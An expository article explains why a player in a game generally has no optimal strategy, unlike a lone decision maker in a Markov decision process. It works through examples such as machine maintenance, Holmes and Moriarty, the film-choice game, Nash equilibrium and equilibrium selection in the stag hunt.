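# Why there is in general no optimal strategy for one player once other players pursue their own payoffs

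## What does an optimal strategy mean when only one party is deciding?

Decision theory is the study of how someone should choose when the result of the choice is uncertain. Game theory extends it to situations where the result depends on the choices of several people with their own aims, such as firms setting prices, bidders at an auction, or two drivers meeting on a narrow road. The fields share much of their mathematics, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put both on a formal footing in 1944. A lone decision maker facing uncertainty has a best strategy, and there are standard methods for computing it. But a player in a game generally has no strategy that is best in the same sense, because how good each strategy is depends on what the other players choose.

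*Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), a textbook that covers decisions by one party and by several, defines an optimal strategy as one that maximises expected payoff "for a given environment". Requiring a given environment is more demanding than requiring the maximum expected payoff.

### Acts, states and expected payoffs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected payoff with a person about to take a long walk. The walker has two acts available, taking an umbrella or leaving it at home. There are two states, meaning conditions outside the walker's control that affect the result: it rains or it does not. Each pair of an act and a state leads to an outcome, and a number, the payoff, measures how good that outcome is for the walker. (Philosophers and economists usually call this number utility.) The expected payoff of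 an act is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × payoff(act, state), summed over all states.

Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but has to carry it, which is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Without it, the walker gets 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The expected payoff is 5 for taking the umbrella and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so the walker should take it.

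The sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. If being wet is worth 2, being encumbered 4 and being dry and free 8, the outcomes rank the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected payoff, 4.4 compared with 4. Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change any decision.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified averaging payoffs with a theorem. If a person's preferences among gambles satisfy a short list of conditions (for instance, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then we can assign payoffs to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected payoff. These payoffs need not be proportional to money. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that most people would take a sure sum of nearly a million over an even chance of two million or nothing. The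 theorem allows for this because the second million can add less to the payoff than the first.

In the umbrella problem, the probability of rain is the same whichever act the walker chooses. Many other decisions need a richer model, because what someone does today changes the situation they will face tomorrow.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process models one decision maker acting over time in a random environment. In Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, the process has a finite set of states and, in each state s, a finite set of available actions. Taking action a in state s yields a payoff r(s, a), called a reward in this literature. The process then moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The decision maker sees the new state and acts again, and this repeats without end.

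The decision maker compares endless streams of rewards using a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. The sum is the stream's payoff. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 one step from now is worth 90 now.

A policy is a complete plan: it specifies what to do after every possible history of states and actions, and it may call for a random choice. There are infinitely many policies, so it is far from obvious that a best one exists, or that anyone could write it down. The way through is an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Let V(s) stand for the highest expected payoff attainable from state s. Then

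V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], where the sum is over all next states s′.

The value of a state is thus the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the process goes next, for the action that makes this total largest. V appears on both sides, but we can still find it by starting from any guess at the values, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result, which is a better guess. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, shows that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a single solution.

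In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a fixed γ below 1, every state has exactly one optimal value, and some policy attains all of these values at once. This policy needs neither memory nor randomness, since it assigns one action to each state. More than one policy may be optimal, as when two actions have identical effects, but all optimal policies attain the same values. This theorem goes back to the statistician David Blackwell, and *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof.

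The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* offers an intuition for why memory is unnecessary. If two histories end in the same state, the decision maker has the same plans available after each, with the same prospects, because rewards and transitions from then on depend only on that state. If a policy acts differently after the two histories, the decision maker can use the better continuation after both and lose nothing. Randomness is also unnecessary, because an average of several numbers never exceeds the largest of them.

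### A worked example

D'Andrea (2011), in *Quiz 1*, set students at ETH Zurich a problem about a machine that starts each week either running or broken. The following version puts numbers into it and lets the machine go on indefinitely. A machine that runs all week earns 100, and one that fails earns nothing and starts the next week broken. The owner's options are these:

| State | Action | Cost | Chance of running all week | Expected reward this week |
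|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Leave alone | 0 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Running | Maintain | 35 | 0.9 | 55 |
| Broken | Repair | 85 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Broken | Replace | 120 | 1.0 | −20 |

Let γ be 0.9. An owner who looked only at the current week would leave a running machine alone, since 60 is more than 55. To check whether that is right over the long run, try the policy of maintaining a running machine and repairing a broken one. Its values must satisfy

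V(running) = 55 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(running) + 0.1 V(broken)]

V(broken) = 5 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(running) + 0.1 V(broken)]

The solution is V(running) = 505 and V(broken) = 455. Leaving a running machine alone for a week instead gives 60 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 505 + 0.4 × 455) = 496.5, which is less than 505. Replacing a broken machine instead gives −20 + 0.9 × 505 = 434.5, which is less than 455. No other action does better in either state, so 505 and 455 solve the Bellman equation and the policy is optimal.

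A machine that starts next week running is worth 50 more than one that starts it broken. Maintenance raises the chance that the machine starts next week running by 0.3, which is worth 15 next week, or 13.5 today after discounting. It also adds 30 to this week's expected earnings, so the total benefit is 43.5, which exceeds the cost of 35.

With only four policies of the simple kind, one can also compute the value of each and compare:

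| Policy | Value if running at the start | Value if broken at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain, repair | 505 | 455 |
| Maintain, replace | 488 | 419 |
| Leave alone, repair | 444 | 401 |
| Leave alone, replace | 388 | 329 |

The same row is highest in both columns. Blackwell's theorem extends this to every finite problem of this kind, so the owner never has to accept a worse result from one starting state to get a better one from another.

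The optimum does depend on the terms of the problem. With these costs, maintenance is worthwhile only if γ is above one third, so a sufficiently impatient owner should skip it. D'Andrea's original machine is scrapped after a set number of weeks, so the best action can also depend on how many weeks remain. Maintaining a running machine is worthwhile with as few as two weeks left, but in the final week it would cost 35 and gain only 30, because there are no later weeks to benefit.

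Other criteria lead to the same kind of answer. Hillier and Lieberman, in *Markov Decision Processes*, consider a machine with four conditions, from good as new to inoperable, and minimise its long-run average weekly cost. Replacing the machine only when it becomes inoperable costs $1,923 a week. Also overhauling it whenever it shows major deterioration lowers the cost to $1,667, the lowest of the four policies they compare. When they also allow policies that choose actions at random, the best policy they find still involves no randomness.

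### What the environment may and may not do

All of this assumes that the transition probability p(s′ | s, a) depends on the current state and action, but not on the policy that chose the action. This assumption is easy to overlook because it is so plainly true in problems about machines and weather. Neyman notes it when he writes down the probabilities of the possible histories, where the decision maker's strategy enters the formula for the actions but not the formula for the next state. A fixed environment is one that responds to actions according to the same law, whatever strategy the decision maker adopts.

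A fixed environment can be random, as the machine is, and it can respond to what the decision maker does, as when maintenance changes the chance of a breakdown. It can also be hidden. In Georgia Tech's *Machine Repair Example*, the owner never observes the machine's condition directly and relies on inspections that are sometimes wrong. Memory then becomes useful, because past inspections are evidence about the present condition. The environment is still fixed, because the machine fails with probability one third in each period of operation, whatever plan the owner has for reading the inspections.

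The assumption does exclude a dependence on the plan itself. For example, a maintained machine might run all week with probability 0.9 if its owner intended to replace it after a breakdown, but only 0.7 if its owner intended to repair it. The Bellman equation cannot represent this difference, because both owners take the same action in the same state and the equation assigns one set of probabilities to each state and action.

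The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with trying to do the same to a person. The rock's weight and the slope of the ground don't depend on the kicker's intentions, but the person may see the kick coming and step aside or hit back. The entry calls choice in the first kind of situation "parametric". Choice is still parametric when there is danger. A traveller choosing between a bridge with a 10% risk of falling rocks and one with a 20% risk of cobra bites can measure the risks and pick the lower. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Multiagent Framework*, uses the traditional name "nature" for everything in the environment that has no values and does not act strategically.

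### The vocabulary of games

Once some part of the environment has aims of its own, the situation is a game, and its description needs a few more terms.

A player is a decision maker with its own payoffs. In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. If the pennies match, the first player wins the second player's penny. Otherwise, the second player wins the first player's penny.

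A strategy is a complete plan for a player. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a pure strategy, one without randomisation, as specifying the player's choice every time she has to choose. That is a single choice in matching pennies, such as "heads", but a reply to every position that could arise in chess. A strategy is the same thing as a policy in a Markov decision process.

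A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player, such as "heads for the first, tails for the second". A game assigns payoffs to profiles because no player's strategy determines the outcome alone.

A payoff matrix sets out the payoffs when two players each choose once. The rows are the first player's actions, the columns are the second player's, and each cell gives the first player's payoff followed by the second's. For matching pennies it is:

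| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A player using a mixed strategy chooses an action at random with set probabilities, for example by tossing the coin instead of placing it. The players randomise independently, so the probability of each cell is the probability of its row times the probability of its column. A player's expected payoff is the average of their payoffs in the cells, weighted by these probabilities. If the first player shows heads with probability p and the second with probability q, the first player's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

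A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff against given strategies of the others. Against an opponent who shows heads six times in ten, a first player who shows heads with probability p earns 0.2 × (2p − 1) on average. This is largest at p = 1, so the best response is always to show heads. Against an opponent who shows heads exactly half the time, every strategy earns zero on average, so all are best responses. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

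In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add to zero, so with two players, one's gain is the other's loss. Matching pennies is an example because the two payoffs in every cell of its matrix add to zero.

In a general-sum game, the players' interests may partly agree and partly conflict. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give the example of a couple choosing between two films. Each gets 0 if they go separately. If they go together, the one who prefers the film gets 2 and the other gets 1. Both therefore want to go together, but they disagree about which film to see.

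Best response is the closest of these terms to the single decision maker's optimum. Neyman observes that if all the other players in a game played over time use fixed strategies that depend only on the current state, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process. The others' choices then affect the transition probabilities and rewards just as the machine's breakdowns did, and solving the Bellman equation gives that player's best response.

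## Why is there no best strategy once the others are choosing too?

To find a best response, a player needs to know the other players' strategies, and usually does not. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from this difficulty in their 1944 book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Early in the first chapter, they compare a person living alone with a person who trades with others, and argue that the two face different kinds of mathematical problem.

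### Crusoe and the trader

Robinson Crusoe, living alone, has certain goods and certain wants, and he tries to satisfy the wants as fully as he can. This is an ordinary maximum problem, because no one else controls any of the variables. Everything else that affects his result is what von Neumann and Morgenstern call "dead" data, the physical background of his situation. Some of these data vary, as the weather does, but they follow fixed statistical laws, so Crusoe can put probabilities on them and maximise his expected payoff. The walker with the umbrella and the owner of the machine are in the same position. Having more goods and tools would make Crusoe's calculation longer, but it would still be a maximum problem.

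A trader wants the best result, but the result depends on what the other traders do. Each trader tries to maximise a function but controls only some of its variables, while the others control the rest and try to maximise different functions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern call this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems". They add that the difficulty arises even when each variable can take only a few values, so it does not come from the size of the calculation.

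Suppose two growers sell at the same market, where the price of a crate is 12 minus the total number of crates they bring. Growing costs nothing. If the first grower brings x crates and the second brings y, the first earns x(12 − x − y). The best x is (12 − y)/2, which is 6 when y is 0 and 3 when y is 6. Even after working out this formula, the first grower doesn't know how many crates to bring, because the answer depends on y, which the second grower chooses.

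Von Neumann and Morgenstern reject putting probabilities on y, as one would with the weather, because the other traders follow rational principles too, and what they do depends on what they expect of him. Say the market's records show that the second grower has always brought 6 crates, so the first grower plans to bring 3. But 6 crates is the best choice for someone who expects to have the market to himself. Once the second grower expects 3 crates from a rival, his best choice is 4.5, and the first grower's best reply to that is 3.75. The first grower therefore can't rely on the records once the second expects him to act on them. By contrast, if Crusoe's records show rain in four years out of ten, he can plant accordingly without changing how often it rains.

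Von Neumann and Morgenstern's position also had a historical reason. Selten (2001), in *Die konzeptionellen Grundlagen der Spieltheorie einst und jetzt* ("The conceptual foundations of game theory then and now"), recalls that in the 1940s most scholars took a probability to be the long-run frequency of an event and rejected the idea that it could express one person's degree of belief. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were also writing about games that the same players play only once, so there was no long run over which to count frequencies. Degrees of belief became common in game theory only after the statistician Leonard Savage gave them an axiomatic basis in 1954.

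A grower today could therefore assign probabilities to y without any records. This answers the objection about frequencies, but the second grower's choice still depends on what he expects the first to do, and the first has to account for that when assigning the probabilities.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted that one participant's influence might become negligible in a very large market. A grower who is one of ten thousand can take the price as given, so he is in the same position as Crusoe. But they thought it premature to rely on this before anyone had a theory for small numbers of participants.

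### What an unconditional optimum would require

Shoham and Leyton-Brown give the modern version of the argument in their section "from optimality to equilibrium". They define an optimal strategy for a given environment, but in a game the environment consists partly or wholly of other players who are maximising their own payoffs. They conclude that the idea of an optimal strategy for one player "is not meaningful; the best strategy depends on the choices of others".

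To make this precise, write s_i for the strategy of player i, s_−i for the strategies of all the other players, and u_i(s_i, s_−i) for player i's expected payoff. Two statements about u_i sound alike:

1. For every s_−i, there is a strategy s_i that maximises u_i(s_i, s_−i).
2. There is a strategy s_i that maximises u_i(s_i, s_−i) for every s_−i.

Statement 1 is true in every game with finitely many players and actions. Once s_−i is fixed, each of player i's actions has a definite expected payoff, and a finite list of numbers has a largest member. Statement 2 requires one strategy to maximise player i's expected payoff against everything the others might do. Game theorists call such an unconditional optimum a dominant strategy. Some games have one, but in general statement 2 is false.

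A lone decision maker faces an environment that follows a single given law. There is therefore only one s_−i to consider, and a strategy that is best against it is best against all of them.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown's couple choosing a film shows how statement 2 fails. The films are *Lethal Weapon*, which the wife prefers, and *Wondrous Love*, which the husband prefers. Her payoff comes first in each cell:

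| | Husband: *Lethal Weapon* | Husband: *Wondrous Love* |
|---|---|---|
| Wife: *Lethal Weapon* | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Wife: *Wondrous Love* | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If the husband goes to *Lethal Weapon*, the wife gets 2 by going there too and 0 by going to *Wondrous Love*. If he goes to *Wondrous Love*, she gets 1 by going there too and 0 by going to *Lethal Weapon*, so neither film is best for her in both cases.

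Randomising does not help. If she goes to *Lethal Weapon* with probability p, she earns 2p on average when he is there, which is largest only at p = 1. When he is at *Wondrous Love*, she earns 1 − p on average, which is largest only at p = 0. No value of p is best in both cases, so she has no strategy that is best whatever he does. The same reasoning applies to him.

She might not be sure what he will do. Her best choice then depends on how likely she thinks he is to go to *Lethal Weapon*:

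| Chance that he goes to *Lethal Weapon* | Her payoff at *Lethal Weapon* | Her payoff at *Wondrous Love* | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | *Wondrous Love* |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | *Wondrous Love* |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Either, or any mixture |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | *Lethal Weapon* |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | *Lethal Weapon* |

She should go to *Lethal Weapon* if the chance that he does is more than one third. By the same calculation, the husband should go if the chance that she does is more than two thirds. To estimate what he will do, she has to estimate how likely he thinks she is to go to *Lethal Weapon*, and he has the same problem with her.

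Adding the two players' payoffs does not identify a best outcome for the couple either, because the sum is 3 whichever film they see together. The sum also means little, as Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out, because multiplying one player's payoffs by 1,000 leaves that player's preferences unchanged but can change which outcome has the highest sum. Seeing either film together is still better for both of them than going to different films.

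Statement 2 can fail even when the players are not in conflict. Shoham and Leyton-Brown also describe two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules. Each gets 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 if they don't. Their interests are identical, but the best side for each driver depends on which side the other chooses. There are still joint choices that are best for both drivers, and their only problem is to arrive at the same one.

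### Uncertainty, reaction and choice

An environment can be uncertain, it can react to what a player does, and it can contain others who pursue their own aims. The first two features, which the machine problem had, still leave the player with an optimal strategy, but the third generally does not.

Suppose first that the husband picks his film by tossing a fair coin. The wife doesn't know which film he will see, but at even odds she should go to *Lethal Weapon*.

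Now suppose that the couple face the same choice every week and that the husband follows a rule: he goes to whichever kind of film she saw the week before. He now reacts to everything she does. Yet she faces a Markov decision process with two states, according to which film he is about to attend. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bellman equation gives the following:

- If he is about to go to *Lethal Weapon*, she should go too. They will then be together there every week, and the stream of 2s is worth 20.
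- If he is about to go to *Wondrous Love*, she should still go to *Lethal Weapon*. She spends one evening alone, and he joins her from the next week on, which is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Joining him at his film every week would be worth only 10.

Her optimal strategy is to go to *Lethal Weapon* every time, which exploits his reactions. An opponent who follows a fixed reactive rule is a fixed environment, whether a person with firm habits or a computer program.

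Finally, suppose the husband also chooses how to respond. If he expects her to insist on *Lethal Weapon* for good, joining her is worth 10 to him and staying away is worth nothing. If he expects her to give in after one evening alone, he should hold out for *Wondrous Love*, because getting nothing for one evening and then 2 every week is worth 18. Whether he copies her therefore depends on what he believes about her whole strategy, and she can no longer take his rule as given and optimise against it. He has the same reason to hold out as she does, and if both hold out, each of them sits alone every week and gets nothing.

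Whether an opponent is reacting or choosing can depend on when the choosing happens. A program that plays by a fixed rule only reacts, so it is an ordinary environment for anyone who plays against it. But a programmer who selects the rule by considering who will face it and how they will respond is a player, and in general no rule is best for the programmer regardless of what the others do.

### Holmes and Moriarty

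Morgenstern had been working on this problem since the 1920s. In a 1928 book on economic forecasting, he illustrated it with a Conan Doyle story. Sherlock Holmes is fleeing from Professor Moriarty, who means to kill him. Holmes takes the train from London to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent. As the train pulls out, he sees Moriarty on the platform and assumes Moriarty will hire a faster special train. Holmes can go on to Dover or get out at Canterbury, the only stop on the way. Moriarty has the same two options, and each man must choose without knowing the other's choice.

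Holmes's original plan was to go to Dover. Moriarty can work this out, so he will go to Dover. Holmes can work that out too, so he should get out at Canterbury. But Moriarty can anticipate this and stop at Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on the train to Dover. After four steps the reasoning is back where it began. Each step is a best response to the one before it, and each gives the other man a reason to change his plan. Holmes can't find an answer by reasoning further, because the same steps repeat.

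Morgenstern concluded that so much thinking would lead to no action, or that the less intelligent man might as well give himself up at Victoria Station. Von Neumann noted a similar circularity in his 1928 paper on parlour games. A player's result depends on what the other players do, and what they do follows from the same selfish motives that the theory is trying to work out for the first player.

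The 1944 book returns to the story and puts numbers on it. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, a short paper about the passage, reproduces Moriarty's payoffs:

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets out at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty gets 100 for catching Holmes and loses 50 if Holmes escapes abroad. He gets 0 if Holmes slips away at Canterbury, because Holmes is then alive but still in England. The game is zero-sum, so Holmes wants Moriarty's payoff to be as low as possible.

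Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoid this circular reasoning by having both men randomise. Holmes should go to Dover with probability 0.4 and Moriarty with probability 0.6. Against this Holmes, Moriarty expects 0.4 × 100 = 40 from going to Dover, and 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 100 = 40 from stopping at Canterbury, so he gains nothing even if he knows Holmes's exact probabilities. Selten describes this protection against an opponent who knows one's strategy as von Neumann and Morgenstern's main interpretation of mixed strategies. If there were a fully convincing theory of how to play, everyone would know it, so each player would know the strategies it recommended for the others. Those strategies must therefore be safe to follow even when the opponent has worked them out.

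The recommended mixture is not Holmes's best choice against everything Moriarty might do. If Holmes knew that Moriarty was certain to go to Dover, he should get out at Canterbury rather than randomise, because that would hold Moriarty's payoff to 0, while the mixture would still give Moriarty 40 on average.

If both men follow the recommended probabilities, the chance that they end up at the same station is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. In Conan Doyle's version, Holmes gets out at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go past. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remark in a footnote that each man does what he was more likely to do anyway, but that the happy ending is misleading, because Holmes was "as good as 48% dead" when his train left London. They also recall Morgenstern's earlier suggestion that the journey was unnecessary and Holmes could have surrendered at Victoria Station. Carter objects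 that they confuse an expected payoff with an outcome, since Holmes will either live or die, and that he should insist on making the trip. The remark may have been partly a joke, but Carter is right about the journey. Surrendering made sense only if the cleverer man could predict the other's choice, and cleverness doesn't help anyone predict a random choice.

### Is "not meaningful" too strong?

Taken literally, Shoham and Leyton-Brown's claim that an optimal strategy is not meaningful in a game is stronger than their own chapter supports. Shortly after making it, they observe that a player who knew how the others would play would face a simple problem of maximising a payoff. An optimal strategy against given opponents is therefore well defined, and they call it a best response. They had also already described a game between two users of a computer network in which one action is better whatever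 the other user does, so a user in that game has an optimal strategy without knowing what the other will do.

The lone decision maker's optimum is relative as well, as the machine problem showed. Dependence on the environment is common to both cases.

A full description of the machine problem includes the probability of a breakdown. An owner who doesn't know this probability can estimate it, and doing so won't change how often the machine fails. A full description of a game includes the players, their actions and their payoffs, but not s_−i, the strategies of the other players. They have yet to choose these strategies, and will do so partly on the basis of what they expect player i to do. More precisely, the claim is that the description of a game does not, in general, determine an optimal strategy for each player.

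A theorist might try to work out what rational players would do and advise each player accordingly. Selten explains that if the theory recommends exactly one strategy to each player, each recommendation must be a best response to the others. Otherwise at least one player who expected the rest to comply would gain by deviating, and the theory would be a self-destroying prophecy. Advising both growers to bring 6 crates fails because the price would fall to zero, and either grower would earn more by bringing 3. Advising both to bring 4 meets the condition, since the best reply to 4 crates is 4.

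## What does equilibrium offer in place of an optimum?

Advice to both growers to bring 4 crates holds up because 4 is each grower's best reply to 4. The mathematician John Nash turned this condition into a general definition in 1950. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile s* in which, for every player i and every strategy s_i that player could use instead,

u_i(s*_i, s*_−i) ≥ u_i(s_i, s*_−i).

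The inequality has to hold for all players at once, so equilibrium is a property of the whole profile. In the film game, the wife's choice of *Lethal Weapon* is part of an equilibrium if her husband goes there too, but not if he is certain to be at *Wondrous Love*. The machine owner's policy can be called optimal on its own, but whether the wife's strategy is part of an equilibrium depends on what her husband does.

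A profile is an equilibrium if no player could gain by changing strategy while everyone else's strategy stays fixed. Checking each player's single actions is enough, because the expected payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs of the actions it mixes. Shoham and Leyton-Brown call an equilibrium strict if every player would lose by any such change, and weak if some player has another strategy that does equally well. The profile in which both growers bring 4 crates is a strict equilibrium.

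### Why players may have to randomise

Matching pennies has no equilibrium without randomness. If both pennies show heads, the second player would rather show tails. If she does, the first player would rather show tails too, but then she would prefer heads, and so would he once she switched. In each of the four outcomes, one player would gain by switching. The only equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability 1/2. Each then earns 0 on average, and neither can change that by switching strategy alone.

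A finite Markov decision process never requires randomness, and neither does a best response. Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, the first player does as well by always showing heads as by randomising. He randomises in equilibrium because the second player's strategy must also be a best response, and if he always showed heads she would always show tails. Rasmusen (2005), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, uses the example of American football. Passing generally gains more yards than running, but teams still run part of the time because the defence would otherwise prepare for the pass.

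### Why an equilibrium always exists

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may use mixed strategies. His 1950 proof works with best-response sets. In matching pennies, let p and q be the probabilities with which the first and second players show heads:

- The first player's best response is p = 1 if q is above 1/2 and p = 0 if q is below 1/2. If q is exactly 1/2, every p is a best response.
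- The second player's best response is q = 0 if p is above 1/2 and q = 1 if p is below 1/2. If p is exactly 1/2, every q is a best response.

On a square with axes p and q, these two rules form bent lines that cross only at (1/2, 1/2).

For any profile s in a general game, let B(s) be the set of profiles in which each player uses a best response to s. An equilibrium is a profile s that belongs to B(s). The set B(s) is never empty, since some action is always best. If it contains two profiles, it also contains everything between them, since any mixture of two best responses is a best response. And if a sequence of profiles converges and their best responses also converge, the limit of the best responses is a best response to the limit of the profiles. A theorem of the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that, under these conditions, some profile s belongs to B(s), as long as the space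 of profiles is bounded and has no gaps. Mixed strategies fill the gaps. Without them, matching pennies has only four separate profiles, and the best-response rule cycles through them, so none is an equilibrium.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown present a later version of the proof, published by Nash in 1951, which replaces the sets with a single adjustment. The adjustment increases each action's probability by the amount the player would gain by switching to that action from their current strategy, counting a loss as zero. It then divides the results by their total so that the probabilities again sum to 1. If both players are showing heads in matching pennies, the second player would gain 2 by switching to tails, so her probability of tails rises from 0 to 2/3. The first player has nothing to gain by switching, so his strategy doesn't change.

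The adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some profile unchanged. In that profile, each player's expected payoff is an average over the actions they use, so at least one of those actions pays no more than the average and has a gain of zero. Its probability can stay the same only if the divisor is 1, which means that all of the player's gains are zero. This holds for every player, so the profile is an equilibrium.

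The solution of the Bellman equation is also a fixed point, but repeated substitution shrinks the error at every step. Repeating Nash's adjustment need not converge. Starting from p = 0.6 and q = 0.5 in matching pennies, two rounds lead to p = 0.5 and q = 0.36, which is farther from the equilibrium than the starting point. The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but gives no method for finding it.

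### The indifference rule

When a player mixes in equilibrium, all the actions they use must have the same expected payoff. If one had a higher expected payoff than another, the player could gain by playing it more often. These payoffs depend on what the opponent does, so the requirement that one player be indifferent between those actions determines the other player's probabilities.

Rasmusen shows this with a government that wants to help a pauper who looks for work but not one who doesn't. The pauper would look for work only if he couldn't rely on aid. The government's payoff comes first in each cell:

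| | Pauper looks for work | Pauper does not |
|---|---|---|
| Government gives aid | 3, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Government gives no aid | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

As in matching pennies, in every cell one player would gain by changing strategy. Suppose the pauper looks for work with probability w. The government's expected payoff is 3w − (1 − w) from giving aid and −w from withholding it. The two are equal when w = 0.2. If the government gives aid with probability a, the pauper's expected payoff is 2a + (1 − a) from looking for work and 3a from not looking. These are equal when a = 0.5.

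The pauper's 0.2 depends only on the government's payoffs, and the government's 0.5 depends only on the pauper's. As a result, penalties affect behaviour quite differently from what one might expect.

The rule also creates a difficulty, because the pauper has no reason to choose 0.2 rather than 0.1. Both give him the same payoff as long as the government keeps to its strategy. But the government's best response to 0.1 is never to give aid, so the equilibrium depends on an indifferent person choosing exactly the right probability. Rasmusen finds this more troubling than the common objection that people don't act at random. He points out that some do, such as the American tax authority, which picks some of the returns it audits at random.

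One response is to imagine many paupers, a fifth of whom always look for work while the rest never do. Nobody then randomises, but this doesn't explain why a particular pauper is in one group rather than the other. Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, explained this by supposing that each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons that only the player knows. Almost everyone then strictly prefers one action. Opponents can't observe the reasons, so the choices look random to them, and as the variations shrink, the frequencies of the actions approach those of the mixed equilibrium. This gives the probabilities a meaning, but it doesn't help a player decide what to do, because players gain nothing by following their own equilibrium probabilities.

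### Several equilibria

All optimal policies in a Markov decision process attain the same values, so it doesn't matter which one the decision maker picks. Equilibria don't have this property. The film game has three:

| Equilibrium | Wife's chance of *Lethal Weapon* | Husband's chance of *Lethal Weapon* | Wife's payoff | Husband's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at *Lethal Weapon* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
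| Both at *Wondrous Love* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mixed | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each member of the couple goes to *Lethal Weapon* with the probability that makes the other indifferent between the two films. They end up at different films five times in nine, and both would be better off if they settled on either film.

Equilibrium strategies are also not interchangeable. An owner with two optimal policies can follow either. But if the wife takes her strategy from the equilibrium at *Lethal Weapon* and the husband takes his from the one at *Wondrous Love*, each gets 0. To benefit from an equilibrium, a player needs the others to play the same one, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't specify which one that is.

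The number of equilibria can grow quickly with the number of options. Suppose two friends who have lost touch must each go to one of ten meeting places, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. For any nonempty set of these places, it is an equilibrium for both friends to choose among them with equal probability. This gives 1,023 equilibria, with expected payoffs ranging from 1 down to 1/10 for each friend.

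Even a game with a single equilibrium may leave everyone worse off than they could be. In equilibrium, the two growers bring 4 crates each and earn 16 each. If both brought 3, the price would rise to 6 and each would earn 18. They can't rely on each other to do this, because a grower who expects the other to bring 3 crates would bring 4.5 and earn 20.25.

### Choosing among equilibria

The economist John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to give every game a single solution in their 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. Two of their criteria can be explained with a stag hunt. Two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone:

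| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. (There is also a mixed one, in which each hunts stag with probability 3/5.)

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. Players get 5 each for hunting stag together and 3 each for hunting hare, so the stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant.

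Risk dominance takes into account how much a player could lose if the other does something else. In a game of this kind, Harsanyi and Selten calculate what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, and multiply the two losses. A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium gets 3 instead of 5, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4. A hunter who leaves the hare equilibrium gets 0 instead of 3, so the product is 3 × 3 = 9. The larger product makes the hare equilibrium risk-dominant. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and treats both choices as equally likely, would also choose the hare, because the stag is worth 2.5 on average and the hare 3. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the chance that the other hunter does so is above 3/5. If a hare were worth 2 instead of 3, a chance above 2/5 would be enough, and the stag equilibrium would satisfy both criteria.

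When the criteria disagree, the 1988 book gives priority to payoff dominance. Harsanyi later changed his mind and in 1995 proposed a theory based on risk dominance. A hunter who followed the 1988 book would catch nothing if the other hunter followed the 1995 theory. So a selection theory helps only if the players already share it, and agreeing on a theory is a coordination problem much like agreeing on which animal to hunt.

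In the film game, neither criterion selects between the two equilibria in which the couple go together, because neither equilibrium payoff-dominates the other and the product of the losses is 2 for both. A theory that treats the players alike can therefore select only the mixed equilibrium, which is worse for both players than either of the other two.

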